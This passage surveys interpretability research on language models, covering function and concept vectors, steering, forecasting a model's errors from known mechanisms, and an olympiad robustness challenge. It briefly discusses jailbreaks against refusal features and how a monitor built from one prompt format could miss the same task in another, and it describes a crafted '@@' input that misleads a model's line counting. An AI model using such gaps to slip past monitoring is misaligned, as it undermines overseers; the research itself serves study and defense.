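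Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that such a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that all of these algorithms explain its behaviour. A good explanation should help us predict what the network does with inputs we haven't tried. If a child uses the simple algorithm to solve the matching task with shapes and faces, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A contrived mapping gives us no reason to expect the same of the network, because nothing in the network ensures that arrows will produce the activations the mapping needs. Huang and colleagues used linear mappings to forecast a model's errors on altered tasks.

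Testing on new inputs exposes some contrived mappings, but not every fault. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. But Makelov and colleagues found the 46.7 per cent effect of their misleading direction in GPT-2 on sentences with new names, objects, places and patterns. A dormant pathway can respond just as reliably to a new name as to an old one. Patching the whole component revealed the problem, which more test sentences of the same kind would not have exposed.

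Researchers can also limit their claims to what an intervention has tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse more often on a set of prompts, that supports a claim about the change's average effect on similar prompts. It doesn't show that the activation is the model's mechanism for refusing, that the change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), or what the model would have done on one particular prompt.

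Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a practical example of this limit in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a refusal feature in chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues also imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el". In its training sentences, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. As with the cats and their collars, interventions on such sentences can't show whether the neuron that causes "el" responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession. Until someone tests sentences about female doctors or male nurses, the evidence supports only the claim that the neuron causes "el" in sentences about male doctors.

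## Does a model represent the same task the same way however it is put?

A finding about a task presented in one form may not hold for the same task in another form. People can ask a model for the opposite of a word with examples, with an instruction, as a multiple-choice question, or in French. If the model used one representation in all these cases, researchers could find it in one case and recognise it in the others. Several groups have looked for such a representation and reached different conclusions, partly because they used different criteria to select parts of the network.

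### Extracting a function vector

In 2023 Todd and colleagues found that adding a single vector to a model's activations can make it do a task that its prompt doesn't specify. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same at about that time by another method. Todd and colleagues built their vector from the outputs of attention heads. To get a function vector for antonyms, a researcher would:

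1. write clean prompts, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", and keep those for which the model gives the right answer ("dirty");
2. record what each attention head writes at the last token, and average it over the clean prompts;
3. make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "hot: small, big: cold, clean:", so that the examples no longer show a consistent relation;
4. run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the clean prompts, and measure how much likelier the right answer becomes;
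5. repeat this for every head, average the results over many prompts and tasks, and add up the clean averages of the heads with the largest effects.

The quantity in step 4 is the head's causal indirect effect:

effect of head = P(right answer | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | corrupted prompt)

Suppose the model gives "dirty" a probability of 4 per cent on the corrupted prompt and 19 per cent after the replacement. The head's effect is then 0.15. Because the clean prompts end in different words, averaging mostly removes what is specific to any one answer. In GPT-J, a model with 448 attention heads, Todd and colleagues used the top ten, so the function vector is

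v(task) = ā(1) + ā(2) + … + ā(10)

where each ā is one head's average output for that task.

The researchers added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. When GPT-J was given a single word and no examples, it did the intended task 5.5 per cent of the time without the vector and 57.5 per cent with it, averaged over six tasks. On prompts with shuffled answers, the vector raised accuracy from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent. Both results count only words that GPT-J gets right when given ten correct examples. The vector had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation in the layers that follow instead of supplying the answer.

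Hendel and colleagues used the whole residual stream instead of singling out particular heads. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) explain how the two methods differ in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. For a task vector, one writes the examples as "small → big", copies the residual stream at the last arrow, and substitutes it at the arrow of a prompt that has no examples. This overwrites whatever the model had already computed there, whereas a function vector is added to it.

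Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors are robust to the form of the input. When they inserted the antonym vector after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", for example, the share of completions containing an antonym of x rose from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent. They also tried 20 other layouts for the examples. Accuracy on bare words averaged 40.0 per cent, lower than with the original layout but far above the 6.2 per cent without a vector. In all these tests, the vector came from one kind of prompt and was inserted into another, so the tests don't show whether the model would produce the same vector by itself if someone put the task differently.

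### One concept in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the vectors that models produce for the same concept in different formats. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple" to "fruit"), causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in open-ended English examples, open-ended French examples and English multiple-choice questions. One multiple-choice question asks for the opposite of "spherical" and offers the lettered options "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy". They ran 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in all, on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5.

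The paper compared function vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a given concept, the function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama model, regardless of concept. The vector for antonyms in multiple-choice form was therefore more similar to the one for plurals in multiple-choice form than to the one for antonyms in open-ended form.

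The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not the format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. They compared these numbers with a table that has a 1 for each pair with the same concept and a 0 for every other pair:

score of head = rank correlation between [similarity of its outputs] and [1 if same concept, 0 if not]

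This method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. A head scores high if its outputs for English antonyms and French antonyms are alike and both differ from its outputs for plurals. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

Concept vectors did group by concept across the formats. This is partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property, but the result is still informative, since a network might not contain any such heads. The vectors also kept some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within one type of question.

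The two methods selected mostly different heads. In the four models, the two top-20 lists shared one, zero, four and one heads. The lists were still related. In the smaller Llama model, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random lists of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about 10. Both kinds of head were also concentrated in similar layers.

### What the two vectors do to "salty"

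To compare the effects of the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt gives three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, then two translations from English to French, then a new English word. Models tend to translate the new word. For "salty", the larger Llama model gave "sa", the start of the French "salé", a probability of 49 per cent, and "sweet" 2 per cent. The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

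| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts made the model more likely to give the opposite in French. The one from multiple-choice prompts made it likely to start writing a bracketed letter. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely every time.

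This example is more clear-cut than most. Across concepts, function vectors from English open-ended prompts, the format closest to the mixed prompts, usually had larger effects than concept vectors. Function vectors from other formats often had smaller effects, particularly those from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source format. In every model, the full set of next-word probabilities after steering also varied less between source formats for concept vectors than for function vectors.

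Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt was a bare word. They seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but not to introduce one. In another experiment, Opiełka and colleagues took a concept vector for antonyms from English prompts and added it to a prompt that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. The vector made the Spanish antonym more likely, not the English one, so the model must have got the language from the prompt.

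Someone who wants to control a model would thus do better with a function vector if the format is known, but might prefer a concept vector if it can't be foreseen. The choice is harder for a researcher monitoring a model for a task, because a monitor built from function vectors in one format could miss the same task in another. One built from concept vectors would be more likely to detect it, but would rely on heads with little measured effect on the answer.

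### Do different directions mean different tasks?

The multiple-choice prompts required a letter and the others a word, so the function vectors might have differed only because the models had to output different kinds of answer. Opiełka and colleagues checked this with multiple-choice questions that required a word instead of a letter, and the function vectors still grouped by format.

In the larger Llama model, three heads were among the ten most influential in all three formats. Examining only these heads tests whether format-specific heads had hidden a common signal. The three heads distinguished the concepts within multiple-choice prompts, but their outputs for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were still nearly at right angles.

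The researchers had measured each head's effect by patching between prompts in the same format, which might favour heads tied to that format. When they patched from each format into the others, the five most influential heads again included function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. But patching the most influential head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted English open-ended prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. Patching in the other direction raised it by only 2. So an output from one format can help the model do the task in another, even though the two formats' vectors point in very different directions.

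Two directions in the residual stream can be at right angles and still have the same effect on later layers. For example, suppose those layers compute 2 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ from two numbers in the stream. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both give 2.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested on a larger scale whether similar vectors have similar effects. Nadaf extracted vectors for 12 tasks in six models, using eight wordings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". He then used each vector to steer the model on every other wording of the same task, for a total of 4,032 pairings. In one Llama model, accuracy with antonym vectors was about 74 per cent on both their own wording and the others, while accuracy with vectors for translation into Spanish fell from 83 to 66 per cent. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between a vector and the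 one from the new wording explained at most another 1.1 per cent of the variance in how well the vector transferred.

Nadaf took his vectors from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads, and none of his wordings was a multiple-choice question. He also reported the best accuracy over many layers and steering strengths. His results therefore don't contradict those of Opiełka and colleagues, whose function vectors did produce brackets and French words in the wrong place. But they show that researchers can't infer from the angle between two vectors alone that a model is doing two different tasks. The misplaced brackets are better evidence that format affects behaviour than the right angles are.

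The strength of the intervention may also partly explain the brackets. In the larger Llama model, the researchers multiplied the vector by ten before adding it. If a function vector from a multiple-choice prompt contains both "antonym" and "start with a bracket", amplifying it could make the bracket part dominate, while a patch at ordinary strength in a prompt with no options might mainly transfer "antonym".

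### Examples and instructions

Davidson and colleagues compared two ways to prompt a model for the same task, with a list of examples or with an instruction. Both prompts require the same answer, unlike prompts for English, French and multiple-choice antonyms. The researchers used 50 datasets, most from Todd and colleagues, and had a large Llama model write instructions for each task.

An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so step 3 of the extraction needed a substitute. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with uninformative text of about the same length and probability: random strings of tokens, passages from an encyclopedia, or instructions for other tasks. The resulting function vectors worked, raising accuracy on bare words from below 20 per cent to above 50 in the best models.

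The 20 heads most influential for examples and the 20 most influential for instructions had seven in common in each of the two Llama-3.2-3B models (one of them trained further to follow instructions), and four in common in each of the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random lists of 20 heads from one of the larger models would share fewer than one on average, so the two mechanisms overlap, but not by much.

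If the vectors carry different information about the task, adding both should help more than adding either one alone. This happened in three of the four models. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the gain must come from a stronger push in the same direction. The comparison of heads is better evidence that the vectors differ than the gains in accuracy.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using heads chosen with one kind of prompt and activations recorded with the other. In most cases, accuracy fell less when they filled the instruction heads with activations from examples than when they filled the example heads with activations from instructions. They take this to suggest that the heads important for instructions also play a minor part when the model learns from examples. Their method didn't find a common representation, but they acknowledge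 that this doesn't prove none exists.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, did find a shared representation in one of the same models. They used the model's last step to convert each head's output directly into scores for words. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words for the task itself. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "cities" both for the instruction "The capital city of Japan is" and for the examples "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The same head produced "companies" when the prompt asked who makes a product. Over 17 tasks, an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for examples and instructions.

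The gap between 73 per cent and four heads out of 20 comes largely from the different criteria for selecting heads. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on answers, averaged over many tasks. Yang and colleagues counted a head for a task if, in at least a tenth of the prompts, at least one of the head's top ten words described that task. This rule is lenient and depends on the researchers' own list of descriptive words, though lists from other language models selected similar heads.

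Lexical heads affect the answer. When the researchers recorded the heads' average outputs, amplified them and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", the model recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of its performance, depending on the task. For the tasks near 10 per cent, something other than these heads must account for most of the performance. Outputs recorded from examples and from instructions had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't help.

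Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Amplifying the heads corrected some of the failures. One failing prompt was "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", which was meant to make the model name the producer. Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". When a prompt contained an ambiguous example like this, the heads for producers were less active than in unambiguous prompts, and the heads for countries were more active. Naming the producer and naming the country both fit the example, as with "get the coin" and "go to the end", and the model's internal state reflected both.

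Nearly all the tasks in these studies have answers of one or two words. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested a harder task, finding which part of a sentence a negative word applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the answer is everything after "not". One small Qwen model was right 76.0 per cent of the time when it had to copy out the words, but 32.6 per cent when it had to give only the last word. Function vectors and task vectors recovered at most about half of the models' performance on this task, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for picking out the negative word. For tasks like this, a model may have no compact representation that researchers could compare across formats.

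### Changing the scene or only its description

Unlike these experiments, *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) separates what a prompt is about from how the prompt describes it, using models that accept pictures as well as text. A picture shows a red circle to the left of a blue square, and the question is whether the circle is to the left or right of the square. The circle is the target of the question and the square is its anchor. The researchers either swapped the shapes in the picture and kept the question, or swapped them in the question and kept the picture. Either change reverses the correct answer.

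Models that seem competent often fail one of these checks. On a set of photographs, a version of LLaVA answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly, but it answered both a question and its role-reversed counterpart correctly in only 81.0 per cent of cases, and was right on both the original and the swapped picture in 78.3 per cent. Some language models given written descriptions of simple scenes scored 50 per cent by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both members of a pair right.

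To find a direction for position, Song and colleagues recorded activations at the words in the question that name each object. They subtracted the average for objects of the same kind, to remove information about what the object is, and averaged the rest by position:

ID(left) = average over objects on the left of [activation − average for the same kind of object]

They then added ID(right) − ID(left) to the words for the object on the left and subtracted it from the words for the other object, without changing the picture or the question. If the model uses this information, it should now answer as if the objects had swapped places. The table shows how often it did, at the layer where the effect was greatest. In the last row, the input goes to the language model on which the picture-reading model was built.

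| Input | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Written description of the scene | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Written description, language model only | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels and directions for the wrong axis had much weaker effects.

The researchers found a direction for role by subtracting an object's activation when it was the anchor from its activation when it was the target. They used two wordings, "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" and "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?", to avoid mistaking word order for role. Pushing the two objects' activations towards the wrong roles weakened the model's preference for the right answer more than pushing them in random directions did.

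To steer models towards the right roles, Song and colleagues estimated the direction from drawings of coloured shapes and applied it unchanged to photographs. The share of questions that a model got right in both the original and role-reversed versions rose in all nine combinations of model and input, by between 0.5 and 8.8 percentage points. Accuracy on single questions rose in most combinations but fell by 1.2 points in one. Using photographs made this a fair test outside the original conditions. The evidence for role is weaker than for position, because steering position reversed most answers in most settings, while steering role mostly produced gains of a few points.

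Paperno, who co-wrote the paper, gives the Fregean reading in his talk, though the paper itself doesn't use Frege's terms. On this reading, the position direction corresponds to a property of the things referred to, because it changes with the scene but not with the question. The role direction does the reverse, so it corresponds to a component of the sense. He thinks the experiment confirms that the two can be separated inside a model.

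This interpretation works for complete statements. "The circle is to the left of the square" and "the square is to the right of the circle" describe the same arrangement but swap the objects' roles. It doesn't work as well for the questions the models received, because the two questions have opposite answers, which makes them more like two tasks than one task described in two ways. The closest match to the morning star and the evening star is the pair of wordings about the square and the triangle, which have the same objects, roles and answer. Song and colleagues averaged over the difference between those wordings because they weren't interested in it.

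The answers also can't show which kind of information an intervention changed, because swapping the positions and swapping the roles both turn "left" into "right". The case for two separate directions therefore rests mainly on how the researchers constructed them. They could test it further by steering the model and then asking which side of the picture the circle is on, since the answer should change only when they steer the circle's position, not its role. The study also covers only left, right, above and below, with questions built from templates and three models of moderate size.

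### Does the split match sense and reference?

Opiełka and colleagues don't mention Frege either, but their two vectors could be interpreted in his terms. A concept vector stays much the same when the format changes, as Venus does under its two names, so it might capture what the task is. A function vector changes with the format, so it might capture how the prompt presented the task. The model's answers depend mainly on the function vector, just as people's reactions to Clark Kent depend on whether they think of him as Superman.

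If the reference of a task is the whole mapping from inputs to correct outputs, the formats don't share a reference. English antonym prompts map "salty" to "sweet", French ones map "salé" to a French word, and multiple-choice prompts map a word and four options to a letter. A function vector that favours French answers is correct if it came from the French prompts. At least some of the difference between function vectors therefore comes from a difference in the task itself. Davidson and colleagues' prompts fit Frege's distinction better, because an instruction and a list of examples both require the same answer, "Cairo". The two function vectors from those prompts are the best candidates here for two senses of one task.

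A concept vector is too general to specify a mapping. The vector from English prompts made a Spanish answer more likely in a Spanish prompt, so it seems to contribute something like "opposite", with the context supplying the rest. Function vectors contain more than the manner of presentation, since they differ between concepts even within a single format. Opiełka and colleagues describe the difference as one of abstraction, with concept vectors standing for "antonym" and function vectors for something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". That seems to fit the evidence better than a division into reference and sense. In Frege's terms, both vectors would be ways of presenting a task, one coarser than the other, and neither would contain the reference, because a mapping isn't a state of the network.

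The two sets of heads may also be less separate than they appear. The researchers measured causal effects one head at a time, which can miss heads that have backups. Their search for stable heads required each head to distinguish all seven concepts, so it could miss a head that is stable only for antonyms. Both searches could therefore miss a head that is stable and influential. The lexical heads that Yang and colleagues found suggest that such heads exist, at least for examples and instructions.

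Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possible roles for concept vectors in the computation. The concept-vector heads might detect the task and pass this information to the function-vector heads, which carry it out. In that case, ablating all the concept-vector heads together should weaken the function vector and lower accuracy. Or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that the model doesn't normally need, in which case ablating them should matter only when the function-vector heads are also missing.

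## Can known mechanisms predict a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs?

A researcher who has found the internal steps behind a model's right answers could check whether the model follows the same steps on an unfamiliar input. If it doesn't, its answer is suspect. Huang and colleagues tested this idea by trying to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones on slightly changed prompts. They compared methods that use a known mechanism with methods that don't.

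### Locating two comparisons

Their price task asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." The numbers lie between 0 and 20. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answers 96 per cent of these questions correctly. The proposed algorithm, which comes from earlier research on another model, makes two comparisons:

answer "yes" if (price > lower bound) and (price < upper bound)

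Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where Llama stores the result of each comparison. Suppose the base prompt is the question above, for which both comparisons are true. The source prompt asks whether a $6 item costs between $8 and $12, so only the upper-bound comparison is true. If we copy only the lower-bound result from the source into the base, the algorithm's answer changes from "yes" to "no". If we copy only the upper-bound result, which is true in both prompts, the answer stays "yes".

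DAS adjusts a set of directions at one layer and token until swapping the activation's components along them has these effects. It does this by reducing

loss = average over pairs of [−log P(algorithm's answer after the swap)]

A pair adds 0.69 to this average if the model gives the algorithm's answer a probability of 50 per cent, but only 0.11 if the probability is 90 per cent. The researchers trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, and repeated the search at different layers and tokens. The best match for both checks was at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower bound and layers 11 and 12 for the upper bound. If the price is already too low, the model may skip the upper-bound check without changing the answer.

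Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign reduced accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent. A version with typing errors, "Does the item cost b/t $5 && $10?!!", reduced it to 80 per cent. The researchers chose changes that lowered accuracy because they needed errors to predict.

### From a mechanism to a forecast

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the result of a comparison made in the new prompt has the right effect when inserted into a familiar one. For example, the new prompt might ask whether an item priced at 7 lire costs between 5 and 10 lire. The researchers save the part of the activation that should hold the result of the lower-bound check. They then insert it while running the model on a dollar prompt that it had correctly answered "no" because the item was too cheap. If the model made the comparison properly in the lira prompt, the answer should change to "yes".

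They repeat this with k familiar prompts and count how often the model gives the answer that the algorithm requires:

score(new prompt) = (1/k) × Σ [answer after the swap in prompt i = algorithm's answer]

The bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If 18 of 20 swaps succeed, the score is 0.9. The researchers run the upper-bound check the same way. Another version of the score uses the probabilities of the first few words of the answer instead of the answer itself.

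Averaging over many prompts matters because each one has different numbers and wording. If V is the result of the comparison and B is everything else in the activation, the score estimates

P(answer | V) = average over B of P(answer | V, B)

A low score means V doesn't reliably lead to the expected answer, so something other than V may have produced the model's answer to the new prompt.

To know what answer to expect after a swap, the researchers need to know what value V should have in the new prompt. Huang and colleagues allow that value to come from either the prompt or the model's own answer. Only the second would help someone who doesn't know the right answer, because anyone who can make the comparison using the prompt can check the model's answer directly.

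Value probing is a cheaper method. The researchers train a linear classifier to tell "true" from "false" in the part of the activation that DAS found, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the likelier value:

score(new prompt) = max over v of P(V = v | activation)

If the classifier is 97 per cent sure that the comparison came out true, the score is 0.97. If the activation lies between the two groups, the score might be 0.55, which suggests that the model didn't make the comparison clearly. Huang and colleagues expected low scores for activations far outside both groups as well. That seems less certain, because linear classifiers often become more confident further from the boundary.

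The two established methods used for comparison work without a known mechanism. A confidence score averages the log-probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, usually taken at the last token of the prompt.

### Five tasks

The other four tasks were:

- naming the person in a sentence whose name isn't repeated, as in the example about Mary and John;
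- giving the country of a city;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects;
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when a user asks which book a passage comes from.

For each task, the researchers used a mechanism from earlier work, though some were only partial. Every test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUC-ROC on familiar prompts and then on one altered version of each task. Where a method has several versions, the figure is for the best one in that setting.

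| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | above 0.99 in both |
| Countries: examples all from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
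| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar price questions, which used the dollar sign, the ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation. With the lira sign, the probe was only moderately better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation did almost as well as before. A researcher who compared the methods only on dollar prompts would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on lira prompts. In another test, which rephrased the task about names, the probe's AUC-ROC was 0.44, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

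Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. Huang and colleagues report that its average AUC-ROC was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods.

Some of this advantage might come from the simulation rather than the choice of activations. Comparing correctness probes trained in the same way on different activations isolates the effect of that choice. With Chinese names, a probe on the activations found by DAS scored 0.81, against 0.61 for a probe at the last token. In the price task with the lira sign, the scores were 0.69 and 0.63. The choice of activations therefore helps by itself, but most of the gain in the price task came from the simulation.

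Knowing the mechanism was most useful when a change to the prompt led the model to make many more errors than usual. In the task about countries, each prompt gave two example cities from a single country and asked about a city elsewhere. When the examples were from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell by only one point, and the best confidence score did as well as counterfactual simulation (both 0.93). The best confidence score reached only 0.79 with examples from Panama and 0.74 with examples from Suriname, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

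### Where the advantage was small

On ordinary exam questions, confidence scores slightly outperformed counterfactual simulation. The known mechanism covers only how the model selects an option from a list, not how it works out a problem in abstract algebra or international law, so it leaves out most of the reasons for a wrong answer. When the misleading option ("The correct answer is A") was added, simulation did slightly better than confidence scores. This may be because the extra option interferes with selecting an answer, which is the part researchers understand.

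Confidence also predicted correctness better than simulation when the passages in the Harry Potter task were longer, scoring 0.93 against 0.86. It did much worse on the price task, where the model writes a free-form answer. The probability of the word "yes" or "no" within that answer predicted correctness no better than guessing, even on dollar prompts.

Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour best predict whether its answers are correct. But they also found that some activations in earlier layers predicted errors poorly, even though swapping them strongly affected the answer. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it answers correctly. For example, if a model always reads the price correctly and goes wrong only in the comparison, checking its reading of the price won't reveal the error.

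Among activations that passed the swapping test less often, those that did better on it generally gave better forecasts. The researchers therefore suggest using forecasts to choose between candidate activations that do equally well under intervention. This might help exclude contrived mappings like those Sutter and colleagues found.

### What the method requires

Both new methods require someone to know the algorithm first. Huang and colleagues suggest that automated tools could propose algorithms, and note that even partial knowledge improved some forecasts. Their search was also linear, so it could miss variables that a model stores non-linearly.

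The tasks are narrow, with short prompts made from templates and answers that a program can mark. Counterfactual simulation also needs a separate run for each familiar prompt, which takes so much computing that the researchers didn't try it on the 70-billion-parameter model in their study.

Testing equal numbers of right and wrong answers makes the methods easy to compare, but real errors may be rare. On the reworded Harry Potter request, the model was right 92 per cent of the time, so 1,000 answers would include 80 errors. With an AUC-ROC of 0.77, a typical cut-off might flag 70 per cent of the errors and 30 per cent of the correct answers. That would be 56 errors and 276 correct answers, so only about one flagged answer in six would be wrong. (The cut-off is illustrative, not from the study.)

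A forecast that the model will answer wrongly also doesn't identify the answer it will give instead. The price task has only one wrong answer, but the data for the country task cover 158 countries. A low score on the country task suggests that the model won't name the city's country, but it doesn't indicate which country the model will name. Predicting the particular mistake would require knowing what the model does when the usual mechanism fails.

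*Inside-Out*, a 2026 study of vision transformers, uses circuits to estimate how well a whole model will perform on unlabelled images, both for choosing a model and for monitoring it in use. Such an estimate could help someone choose between two models even if it doesn't show which answers to distrust.

### Building an input that misleads a model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a mechanism to construct an input on which the model would fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to keep track of how many characters the tokens contain. In effect it starts a new line if

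(line width − characters so far) < length of the next word

In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model should break the line. It gave a line break a probability of 79 per cent.

A linear probe recovered the character count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Most of this curve fits into six dimensions. Replacing the part of the activation in those dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break.

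Attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which they find by attending to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues examined what the heads involved in counting did in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to "@@" instead. These characters separate parts of such a record, so it can make sense to start counting from them. The researchers therefore expected "@@" to disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

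The researchers put "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break as it had before. To test whether any odd characters would do this, the researchers tried 180 different pairs in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of those, like "@@", were associated with code or separators. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

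The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. A line containing "@@" could seem shorter to the model than it was, but if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line. We would expect this if the model were counting from "@@". The mechanism therefore helps explain both why the model fails and which wrong answer it gives.

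Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability should use a model's internal behaviour on ordinary inputs to find inputs that will cause problems. The example is impressive partly because a tester would have had little reason to try "@@" in a paragraph about metals. But the researchers predicted only that one pair of characters in advance and found the others by trying them. They also chose a task that the model does very well and that has an exact right answer. Their first attempt, with probes and patching alone, failed because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

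### Olympiad problems without a known mechanism

A 2026 competition asked for forecasts on much harder tasks. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* as a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve unseen mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model's success is "robust", meaning that it survives changes to the problem, or "spurious".

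The changes include rewording, new variable names, typing errors and irrelevant information. Experts also make some problems unsolvable, so the right response is to say that no solution exists. In the organisers' examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100 to 60 per cent after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another fell from 60 to 30 per cent after typing errors were added.

Entrants may use a model's activations, its weights or the probabilities it assigns to words. The organisers cite Huang and colleagues as related work, but nobody has an algorithm for these problems comparable to the two price comparisons, so entrants have to look for more general signs of fragility. The organisers' probe was right in 58.37 per cent of cases and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning in 69.23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

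The Fields Model Initiative's competition website, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a 25 October 2026 deadline for entries and an 11 December workshop where the organisers plan to present the final results. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, which describes one team's entry, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) predicted robustness from how difficult a problem seemed. They trained linear probes on 497 problems to estimate how long a small Qwen model would reason about each one, and predicted that the model's answer to a new problem was robust if the estimate was below a cut-off.

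On the organisers' hidden validation cases, this method was right on 10 of 14 for small models and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same prediction for each model was right on 9 and 12. In the main track, 11 of the 21 cases involved a model too large for the team to load, and the team's predictions for those cases used no activations. On 34 labelled cases the team could examine, the probe was right on 28, and a method that used only the length of the problem was right on 24. Those 34 cases aren't a clean test, because the team had used them to decide that easier problems should count as more robust.

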